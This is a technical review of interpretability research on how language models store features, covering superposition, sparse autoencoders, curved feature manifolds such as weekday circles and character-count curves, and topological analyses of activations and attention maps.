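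The smallest case shows why the solution changes suddenly. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, and each is active with probability p. The network can give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other, with an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both features in opposite directions. Without a bias, this has an expected loss of p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. The two solutions have very different weights, so the best weights change abruptly as p crosses the threshold. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found it both in calculations and in trained networks as they varied sparsity and importance.

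They then gave a network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied, they defined

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes j = i. In the triangle, Dᵢ = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. As sparsity varied, the features clustered at a few such fractions, each of which belongs to a geometric shape:

| Fraction of a dimension | Arrangement |
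|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron |
| 2/3 | triangle |
| 1/2 | opposite pair |
| 2/5 | pentagon |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (a cube-like solid with one face twisted) |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how to arrange electrons on a sphere to minimise their energy. Larger arrangements often consist of small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes don't interfere with each other.

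*Spectral Superposition* (2026) explains part of this pattern. If the fractions Dᵢ add up to the full number of dimensions, as they nearly do in trained toy models, the features must split into groups in perpendicular subspaces. Each group forms a *tight frame* for its subspace, meaning that its vectors cover every direction equally, as the triangle's vectors do in the plane.

Principal component analysis cannot describe any of these solutions, because it never returns more directions than there are dimensions. But equal, independent features are a special case. In further experiments, the networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that occurred together and opposite directions to features that never did. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model, and were unsure how much would carry over to real networks.

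### Computing takes more room than storing

These toy models only store features and read them back. A transformer also has to combine them, and interference from one layer can spoil the computation in the next. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) therefore uses a strict definition of linear representation. A feature that is either present (1) or absent (0) is linearly represented if some vector r keeps r·h within ε of the correct value on every input. A common weaker definition requires only that a hyperplane separate the inputs with the feature from those without it, so the gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can satisfy the weaker definition even though no MLP layer can make "both are present" linearly separable.

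Their main task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of m features when only a few features are active at once. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, computing ReLU(a + b − 1), so it needs about m²/2 neurons. In their construction, each neuron instead reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it responds only if at least two features in its subset are active. To find the AND of a and b, they average the neurons that read both. Other active features sometimes trigger a few of these neurons, but averaging reduces the error.

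The number of neurons grows only as a power of log m if the inputs arrive on separate wires, and as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the inputs are in superposition. (The abstract gives m^(2/3) for the superposition case, but the theorem in the text gives √m.) Errors would build up over many layers, so the version for deep circuits alternates computing layers with error-correcting layers, and its width grows as m^(2/3).

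Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights represents all these ANDs in the strict sense. A linear probe could therefore find "French and about law" in a network that doesn't use the combination. This is a serious problem for interpreting probes, and possibly sparse autoencoders.

Adler and Shavit establish a limit by counting tasks. Suppose a layer has to rearrange N features, moving each one's value to a chosen new place. There are N! rearrangements, and the same architecture must be able to carry out any of them, so its parameters need at least log₂(N!) bits, or about N log N, to specify which one. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the layers are n × n matrices, then n must be at least proportional to √(N log N). The same limit applies to computing N chosen ANDs. Therefore, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although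 they can store exponentially many.

The construction of Hänni and colleagues doesn't break this limit. It always computes the AND of every pair of features, so there is no choice of pairs to specify. Someone who wants particular ANDs in a particular order has to encode that choice in the vectors that read them off.

The gap between the width needed to store features and the width needed to compute with them grows with the number of features. By the random-sign argument, about 1,400 dimensions are enough to store a million features with interference below 0.2. Rearranging a million features takes at least 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per parameter, that requires a square matrix about 1,500 wide, which is close to the width needed for storage. For a billion features, storage needs only about 2,100 dimensions, but the matrix must be about 60,000 wide.

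Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their lower limit, with a width proportional to √N log N and a constant number of layers. These networks make no errors, but they work only for Boolean features with just a few active at once, and the required width grows exponentially with the number of active features. The lower limit holds for any architecture, even if the network gets some inputs wrong, but it is weaker if the outputs may come in any order. Hänni and colleagues use a similar estimate to suggest that the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders should grow with the square of the number of dimensions, which gives about 17 million entries for 4,096 dimensions.

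### Reading a computation from the signs of the weights

The construction by Adler and Shavit is also a hypothesis about how trained networks compute. Each output feature has its own *code*, a small set of neurons. To compute x₃ AND x₆, both inputs might connect with weight 1 to neurons 4 and 10, which each compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). Other ANDs use other sets, which may overlap. Overlap makes individual neurons hard to interpret, but if it is small, averaging the outputs of a code's neurons still gives the right answer.

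In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for these codes in small networks they had trained on Boolean formulas. For most weights, they recorded only whether the weight was positive, negative or zero. If the codes exist, inputs that belong to the same AND should have positive weights into the same neurons. Such patterns appeared much more often than expected by chance. For some networks, the patterns fully explained the computation, so there was no need to record activations or train a sparse autoencoder.

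They also gave the networks longer and longer formulas. Accuracy broke down when the codes no longer fit into the available neurons, and the networks did not seem to learn another method. This is good evidence that the networks use the codes, because Adler and Shavit had designed the mechanism before anyone looked for it in trained networks.

Most of these networks had a single hidden layer, and each column of the weight matrix belonged to one known input variable. In a transformer, the inputs to an MLP come from the residual stream, whose coordinates can be rotated without changing the model's output. Rotation changes the signs of the weights, so a researcher would first need to know the directions of the input features. Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into one part that decodes features and another that re-encodes them, but they have tried this only in simple cases.

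### Can a sparse autoencoder find the true features?

A sparse autoencoder attempts the decoding from activations alone, by rebuilding each activation h as Dz with a sparse z. Finding both D and z from many examples of h is called *dictionary learning*, which researchers had worked on for decades before applying it to language models, as Barez and colleagues point out. Older methods usually find z by solving an optimisation problem for each example. A sparse autoencoder computes z in one step, with a matrix and a simple nonlinear function, which is much faster but can miss the best z.

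Suppose first that we know D and want only z. There are more unknowns than equations, so many different z give the same h. Compressed sensing is the theory of when sparsity is enough to determine z. Let μ be the largest interference between the unit-length columns of D. If fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features are active, no other z that sparse gives the same h, and minimising ‖z‖₁ over all z that give h finds the right one.

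In the triangle, μ = 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. It fails for two because w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, so the sum of two features can be written using only the third if z may contain negative values. In 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that μ is at least about 1/64 when there are many features, so this guarantee covers at most 32 active features. Random dictionaries have much better guarantees, but a trained network's features may not be arranged at random.

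Usually D is also unknown. We can still prove that only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its columns, if certain conditions hold. Every activation must be an exact sum of at most s features, and no two different lists with s or fewer non-zero values may give the same activation. The dictionary must have the right number of columns, and the data must include enough examples of enough different combinations of features. Even then, training might fail to find that dictionary.

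Each condition may fail in language models. Nobody knows the true number of features, so researchers choose the dictionary size. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse. Some features may also form curves instead of single directions. Many combinations of features never occur, and if two features always appear together in the same proportion, no amount of data can separate them.

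A wrong dictionary can also achieve a lower training loss than the true one. Suppose a model stores "French" and "about law" as perpendicular unit vectors f and l, and a French legal text produces f + l. With the true dictionary, z has two entries of 1, so ‖z‖₁ = 2. If the dictionary has room for an extra column (f + l)/√2, a single entry of √2 rebuilds the same activation, and the penalty falls to 1.41. Adding a column for French legal text therefore lowers the loss, although the model stores only two features.

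A simple test is to train the autoencoder twice with different random starting weights. If the data determined the dictionary and training found it, both runs would give the same columns. In practice the columns can differ, and Barez and colleagues list this instability among the challenges and failure modes of sparse autoencoders. It is therefore safer to treat a dictionary as one useful way to break activations into parts than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

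A feature found in only one run may still be real. If a model with 4,096 dimensions has as many features as the quadratic estimate suggests, a dictionary with 131,072 entries has room for only one in 128 of them, so two runs might each find a different sample of real features. They might also divide the same activations in different ways, neither of which matches what the model computes with. Comparing dictionaries can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers also need to intervene on the features and check the effects.

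*Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a more positive answer for toy models. Under its assumptions, the arrangement of features is identifiable and can be classified as one of a discrete set of geometric types. But the analysis starts from a matrix W whose columns are the features. In a language model, those columns are unknown, and the autoencoder is meant to find them.

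## Are features directions, or do they form curves and regions?

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one column of its dictionary, which builds in the assumption that features are directions. This assumption suits a property that can be present to different degrees, such as the text being in French. It suits the day of the week less well, because the days form a cycle and Tuesday is not a larger amount of something than Monday. If such a feature takes up several dimensions, we also need to know what shape its values form in them.

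### Curves in a space of many dimensions

A *manifold* is a set that looks like ordinary flat space from close enough. A circle is a manifold, since any short piece of it is nearly straight. A figure of eight is not, because zooming in never removes the crossing. The *intrinsic dimension* of a manifold is the number of coordinates it takes to specify a position on it. For example, let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The points

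h(t) = cos(t) u + sin(t) v

form a circle. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because the angle t specifies the point, but it spans a plane, so principal component analysis finds two dimensions. If we add a term cos(3t) w in a third perpendicular direction, the loop ripples up and down and spans three dimensions, while its intrinsic dimension is still one. *Curvature* is the rate at which a curve changes direction as one moves along it. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. Ripples add curvature, and they fit a longer curve into the same amount of space.

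Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around the circle. Projecting each day's activation onto Monday's direction then gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative numbers for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 would detect Monday, so seven directions can still describe this feature. But a list of seven detectors doesn't show that moving two days ahead is the same rotation from any starting day.

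### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is *reducible* if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split them into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. If latitude and longitude are independent, a location splits into two features. Dog breeds are mutually exclusive, so they split into one direction per breed. A point moving round a circle can't be split in either way, because its two coordinates are usually active together and each almost determines the other.

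The team searched for irreducible features by grouping similar dictionary columns of sparse autoencoders and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, this produced a circle for the days of the week and another for the months, each in calendar order. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for the days ranked 9th and the one for the months 28th on a combined score for irreducibility.

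The next question was whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. Of 144 similar problems about months, Mistral solved 125 and Llama solved 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems, so a circle in the activations does not imply that the model can calculate with it.

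To intervene, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. They also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

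These results are good evidence that the plane represents the day of the week. They are weaker evidence about how the model does the arithmetic, because a model that stored seven labelled points and looked up the answer would respond to the intervention in the same way. According to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), a later study by Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that models can represent cyclic concepts as circles without using the circle for the computation.

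### Seven points or a ring?

If the circle represented time continuously, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between the two days. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but concluded that the models represent the days as seven separate states.

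They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, moved a layer 2 activation around it at constant speed, and measured the effect in layer 28. The effect came in steps, changing little near each day and quickly in between. The team also computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer 28 activation with respect to the layer 2 activation, and used its overall size as a measure of sensitivity. Sensitivity had a minimum at each day, and these regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the curve like the spokes of a wheel.

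Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between the days. For sentences giving a clock time and a day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the days. The clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees within the plane, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases about the weather caused similarly small shifts. In prompts where the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. Steps of the same length along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.

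Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. They moved activations from one day's position straight towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. In excerpts from web text, the days at first looked widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After the team subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

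Days of the week may be the concept most likely to form separate points, because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces. If they are right that the days form separate points, the weekday feature would be reducible under the strict definition, because seven separate points can be split into groups that never occur together. Engels and colleagues had already replaced that definition with graded scores, because real features may not satisfy it exactly.

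### A curve that counts characters

A quantity with many ordered values gives a better test of the geometric view. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their lengths in characters, so it has to learn those lengths, count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

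Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A linear regression on the residual stream still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the averages don't lie along a single direction. Ten sparse features were spread along the curve, each active for a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, with two or three active at a time. Averages rebuilt from these ten features followed the curve closely, so the activations can be described either as a curve or as a set of sparse features.

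The curve makes it easier to see how the attention heads work. In a simplified version, a count i is a point on a circle at angle θi, and a line width k is a point at angle θk. If a head's query-key matrix rotates the count by a further angle θε, the attention score is proportional to

cos(θ(i + ε − k)).

The score peaks when the count is ε characters short of the width. A head with ε = 5 responds most strongly at 45 characters in a 50-character line and at 75 in an 80-character line. If counts and widths lay on a single straight line, the score would be proportional to i·k, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking.

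Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have cosine similarities of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly above the count. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern. One head can't distinguish all the distances, because its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. After finding the first such head, the team correctly predicted that others must exist. The combined output of several heads with different offsets separates all the distances. Later in the model, the characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a plane can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

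The causal tests support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace increased the loss mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the word "aluminum" would have exceeded a limit of 50. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was limited to the six dimensions. Some counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting it into the prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

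Linear algebra explains the ripples in the curve. Ideally, each count's vector would be similar to its neighbours' vectors and perpendicular to all the others, but this takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. Keeping only the top eigenvectors of the ideal similarity matrix reduces the number of dimensions but leaves small positive and negative similarities between distant counts. These similarities are a regular form of the interference described in the previous section.

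I think the curve is more useful than the ten directions here, because a single rotation replaces a long list of interactions between features. But the team found the directions first. They had begun with probes and patching and made little progress until they learned from the sparse features which quantities to look for. They could then draw the curve because they knew the variable and could label every token with it, which is much harder for a concept such as an emotion.

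### Why the curves bend

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a general theory of these shapes. It defines a feature as a *metric space*, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The set could be a single value, an interval of years or the circle of dates in a year. The paper's first hypothesis is that each value has its own unit vector, which changes continuously with the value. The vectors then form a shape with the same topology as the set of values. An interval gives a curve, a circle gives a loop and seven separate days give seven points, which is what Gupta and colleagues found.

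One explanation for why features form bent curves is that later layers begin by reading activations linearly. If a model stores a number z between 0 and 1 along a straight line, a linear readout can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant as z increases. If the model also stores z² in another dimension, a linear readout can compute 4z − 4z², which is 1 at z = 1/2 and 0 at both ends. More dimensions allow more such functions. This explains why a bent curve would be useful to a model, but it does not prove that training will produce one.

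The second hypothesis is that when two values are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values and g(d²) falls as d grows. Two unit vectors with this similarity are √(2 − 2g(d²)) apart. Since g(0) = 1, this is approximately √(−2g′(0)) · d when d is small. A path is made up of many such small steps, so the length of any path along the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path between values.

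Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years appeared along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but distances along the curve did not match the number of years between them. Those distances had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with distances between the dates, without any transformation.

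The result for years is weaker than it looks from the number, because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the simpler one had failed. Any smooth curve of finite length perfectly matches some rescaling of an interval, since we can define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. The theory can therefore fail a test only if researchers choose the distance before running it.

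Concepts without an order, such as breeds of dog, may form a different shape. If all the breeds are equally similar to one another, their vectors are the corners of a *simplex*, which is a triangle for three breeds and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues (2024) described categorical concepts more generally as polytopes, shapes with flat sides and corners. A simplex alone is poor evidence of structure, because almost any four vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are the corners of some tetrahedron. Stronger evidence would be unusually regular distances between the corners, or a change in the model's behaviour when one moves between them.

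### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

All these studies isolate one concept at a time. The *manifold hypothesis*, that all of a model's activations or embeddings together lie near one smooth manifold, is a much stronger claim. Researchers often assume it without testing it. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested it on the embedding vectors of four language models.

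Their test counts the tokens within a distance r of a given token. Doubling r doubles the count on an evenly filled curve and quadruples it on an evenly filled surface. On a smooth d-dimensional manifold, the count grows like rᵈ, so a graph of log(count) against log(r) is a straight line with slope d. A significant change of slope at small enough distances is evidence against a manifold. Robinson and colleagues also considered *fibre bundles*, which allow for thickness. A narrow strip looks two-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away, so the slope for a fibre bundle may fall as r grows but should not rise.

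The table shows how many tokens failed the manifold test at a significance level of 0.001. The last column is 0.1% of the vocabulary, the number expected to fail by chance if every neighbourhood were smooth and the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Model | Tokens | Failures | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 |
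| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 |

Robinson and colleagues' smallest reported p-values are between about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, and they say these account for multiple testing. Values this small are hard to attribute to chance even among 50,000 tokens. The number of failures is much weaker evidence, unless the correction already covers the whole vocabulary.

Their other argument is that the slope varies greatly between tokens, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. At small distances in GPT-2, the median estimate was 389, but a quarter of the estimates were 20 or lower and a quarter were 531 or higher. Such high slopes are difficult to measure. At a slope of 389, increasing the distance by 3% would multiply the count by almost 100,000, which is more than the whole vocabulary, so the estimate must come from a very narrow range of distances. Still, the variation is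 a reason to distrust any single figure for the intrinsic dimension of an embedding. It is also a reason to distrust profiles that give one figure per layer, because the result may depend on which tokens the researcher sampled.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a test can also fail because the manifold bends too sharply. Even a clear failure would not contradict the work on days or character counts, because two manifolds can combine into a set that is not a manifold, as when a line passes through a plane. If different tokens have different features, the set of all embeddings could easily consist of many smooth pieces that do not fit together smoothly.

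Robinson and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the embedding persist into the output of a generic transformer. They predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but leave testing this for future work.

### Regions instead of curves

Another approach divides activation space according to what the network does there. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary and a linear function on the other. The boundaries of all the neurons cut the space into polytopes, some of which extend to infinity. Within one polytope the same neurons are active, so the MLP reduces to

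MLP(h) = W₂D(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active neuron and 0 for the others. Each polytope therefore has its own linear map plus a constant, and if we stack several such layers, the later ones cut the polytopes into smaller pieces.

*Tropical geometry* describes these functions with a different arithmetic, in which "addition" means taking the maximum and "multiplication" means ordinary addition. A tropical polynomial is then a maximum of several linear functions. For example, a network with three neurons can compute

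f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2. It equals p − q, where p = max(0, x, 2x − 2) and q = max(0, 2x − 2). The function p changes slope at 0 and 2, and q changes slope at 1, so together they give all the boundaries between regions.

Every ReLU network computes a difference of two maxima of linear functions, with slopes that need not be whole numbers. If a neuron's input is p − q, where p and q are such maxima, its output is max(p, q) − q, which has the same form, and weighted sums of these outputs do too. Questions about regions therefore become questions about tropical polynomials, but these can have as many terms as there are regions, so the translation does not shorten the network's description.

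In 2022, Black and colleagues proposed the *polytope lens*, which uses these regions to interpret networks. Engels and colleagues summarise the proposal as treating places with few polytope boundaries as valid regions for a linear representation. This makes sense because a direction has the same effect throughout one polytope, but its effect may change across a boundary.

The number of regions makes it impractical to study them one at a time. In general position, m boundaries cut an n-dimensional space into

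C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries from m. Three lines divide a plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions. An MLP with 16,384 neurons and 4,096 input dimensions creates about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, so almost every activation a researcher records could be alone in its region. Useful statements have to be about large groups of regions, and the polytopes do not determine how to group them.

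Transformers also contain parts that are not piecewise linear, including layer normalisation, smooth alternatives to ReLU in many models and, most importantly, softmax attention. If we multiply the attention scores by a larger and larger constant, softmax approaches a rule that attends only to the highest score, which looks more like tropical arithmetic. But the boundary between attending to position j and attending to position k is the set where hᵢᵀQᵀK(hⱼ − hₖ) = 0. This equation contains products of activations, so the boundary is curved even in the limit. The limit would also destroy some real mechanisms, such as the counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which estimate the length of a line partly by spreading their attention over many tokens.

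The sensitivity map of Gupta and colleagues keeps part of the idea without using polytopes. It shows regions around the seven days where the network responds weakly to small changes, separated by areas where it responds strongly. Computing the map requires only derivatives, so it also works with softmax and smooth neurons, and there are seven regions to interpret instead of 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. But sensitivity is different from the number of boundaries, because a single linear function can also be very sensitive.

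## What can topology detect in activations?

Researchers already knew which variable to look for when they drew the curve of character counts. Topology might reveal such shapes without labels. It studies properties that stretching and bending don't change, so a circle and an ellipse count as the same shape, but the digits 0 and 8 differ because 0 has one hole and 8 has two.

### Holes in a set of points

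A *connected component* is a piece of a shape in which you can travel between any two points. A *loop* here means a closed path around a hole, so it can't shrink to a point without leaving the shape. *Betti numbers* count such features, where β₀ is the number of connected components, β₁ the number of independent loops and β₂ the number of enclosed cavities.

Recorded activations are separate points, so they have no holes until we connect them. In the usual method, the Vietoris–Rips construction, we pick a distance ε and draw an edge between any two points at most ε apart. We fill in a triangle whenever all three of its edges are present, and do the same for tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional analogues. *Persistent homology* tracks how the resulting shape changes as ε grows from zero, recording the values of ε at which each component or loop appears (its birth) and disappears (its death).

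The four corners of a unit square give the simplest loop:

| Distance ε | Edges | Filled triangles | β₀ | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| from 1 to just below √2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| √2 and above | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The loop forms at scale 1, when the four sides appear, and disappears at √2, when the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square. Its *persistence*, death minus birth, is 0.41. Of the four components, three die at 1 and one lasts forever. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, an idealised version of the days of the week, have a loop that lasts from 0.87 to 1.95.

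At any fixed ε, β₁ can be computed with linear algebra. One matrix maps each edge to its endpoints, and another maps each triangle to its edges. β₁ is the number of independent cycles, which the first matrix maps to zero, minus the rank of the second matrix. At distance 1, the first matrix has rank 3, so there is 4 − 3 = 1 cycle, and no triangle fills it, so β₁ = 1. At √2, there are 6 − 3 = 3 cycles, and the triangles fill all of them, so β₁ = 0. Without filled triangles, β₁ is the number of edges minus the number of points plus the number of components.

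Persistent homology also guarantees that if no point moves by more than η, births and deaths shift by at most 2η, although very short-lived features may appear or vanish. This guarantee doesn't cover added points. If we add one point at the centre of the square, each side completes a triangle with the centre as soon as that side appears, so the loop never exists.

### Attention maps as graphs

In *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (2021), Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues used these ideas to distinguish human-written from machine-written text. They ran each text through BERT, an early transformer, and turned every attention head's weights into a graph. Two tokens share an edge if either attends to the other with a weight above a threshold. Changing the threshold corresponds to changing ε.

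A simple linear classifier took three groups of measurements as input. The first contained Betti numbers and other counts, such as the number of edges, at several thresholds. The second summarised births and deaths. The third measured how far each graph was from a fixed pattern, such as every token attending to the previous one. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

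| Input to the classifier | Web text | Product reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT, fully retrained for the task | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Betti numbers and graph counts | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Births and deaths | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
| Distances to fixed patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three graph groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

The distances to fixed patterns do about as well as the Betti numbers, although they involve no topology. The total persistence of the components, a single number, gave 82% accuracy on web text. For points in space, this number is the length of the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. It is 3 for the corners of a unit square, and one can compute it without homology. Leaving out the loop measurements, which take a lot of computation, reduced accuracy only slightly.

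Kushnareva and colleagues also tested which properties of a sentence the measurements capture, and found information about length and syntax but little about meaning. The method therefore measures how attention is arranged across a text, which is useful for detection, but it doesn't identify what BERT computes with that attention.

### Following loops from layer to layer

In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues tracked loops through the layers of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They represented each prompt by the activation at its last token. In every layer, they connected each prompt to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles. Between adjacent layers, they kept only the edges and triangles present in both. They then used an algorithm called *zigzag persistence* to determine which loops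 continue from one layer to the next, so a loop's birth and death are the layers where it appears and disappears, instead of distances.

The paper describes four phases across the layers. Early layers rearrange the prompts' activations quickly and create many short-lived loops. Loops born in the middle layers tend to last longest, later layers make small adjustments, and the last two or three layers rearrange the activations again. To test this, the team removed blocks of five layers. Removing early layers reduced performance on a reasoning benchmark almost to chance, removing layers after the middle did little harm, and removing the last few lowered performance again.

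This supports the division into phases, but it doesn't show that the loops affect the model's computation, since the model processes each prompt separately. A long-lived loop means that the prompts in a group have kept roughly the same neighbours. Counting how many of its nearest neighbours each prompt keeps would measure this more directly.

Gardinazzi and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones that choose which layers to delete by measuring how similar activations are in different layers, for example by the angle between them. The loop-based method preserved more accuracy in five of 11 comparisons, the same in three and less in three. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral 7B had 53% accuracy after deletion with the loop-based method and 38% with a simpler one, while Llama 2 had 37% and 44%, respectively.

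### Sparse autoencoder features

The blog post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that applying topological methods directly to the weights or activations of language models gave limited insight. The same approach had worked better on VGG16, an image classifier, where weight vectors in the first two layers formed a circle of detectors for edges at different angles. High dimension may be one reason. Nearly perpendicular unit vectors are all about √2 apart, so components merge and triangles fill at almost the same distance, and any loop that forms tends to disappear quickly.

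The team therefore turned to the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2-small. They used a variant of *Mapper*, a method that divides data into overlapping groups and builds a graph with an edge between any two groups that share members. One path through the graph led from features for phrases like "associated with", through "connect" and "belong", to "according to".

A follow-up comment describes a more useful result, a large group of features that respond to the previous token. Automated explanations had mislabelled most of them. Induction heads rely on this kind of information, but the commenter had not checked whether a single attention head produces or reads these features. Since both graphs group features with similar directions or activity, searching directly for similar features might also have found this group.

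### Tests that change the model's behaviour

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, so it can test causal claims. The standard vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) argue that this average may mix together several distinct kinds of refusal. They compute persistent components separately for prompts the model refuses and for those it answers. They then build the steering vector from the activations in the long-lasting refusal components that have no match among the answered prompts.

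They report that this changes behaviour in several model families, but do not claim to outperform established geometric methods. The matching step is also limited because all components are born at distance zero, so the method matches them only by the distance at which they merge. Two clusters in different places would match if they merged at the same distance.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo et al., 2026) uses topology to choose the layer at which to add the vector. For each of about 700 pairs of contrasting prompts, it subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's. It then scores each layer by the total persistence of the components formed by these differences, which is again the length of a minimum spanning tree. The score does not depend on the average difference, and it doubles if every difference is doubled. The standard deviation has the same two properties, so it is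 the natural baseline for judging whether the tree contributes anything.

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a more direct intervention, in which disrupting "hub" neurons, those with the most connections in a network of related activity, did more damage than disrupting random neurons or the most active ones. But "topology" here means the pattern of connections, so hubs are found by counting edges and no holes are computed.

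### Distance, noise and cost

Nguyen and colleagues' results depend heavily on how they measure distance. They compared TopoSteer with an earlier method for choosing layers, using five models and one, two or three steered layers. When they first rescaled every difference to length one, TopoSteer won ten of the 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four. Without rescaling, it won seven, tied one and lost seven. For Qwen2.5-3B with three steered layers, the average probability of the desired answer was 79.7% with rescaling and 61.1% without it, which is lower than the unsteered model's 64.3%. But rescaling discards the lengths of the differences, and those lengths were part of the reason for using the score.

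This sensitivity is general because persistent homology starts from distances, which stretching changes even though it leaves topology unchanged. If we stretch the unit square into a rectangle with sides 1 and 3, the loop through its corners appears only at distance 3 and closes at 3.16. A few large coordinates in a residual stream could hide a loop in the same way. Nearest-neighbour graphs avoid some of this but require choosing the number of neighbours. Gardinazzi and colleagues chose four because it gave the most holes.

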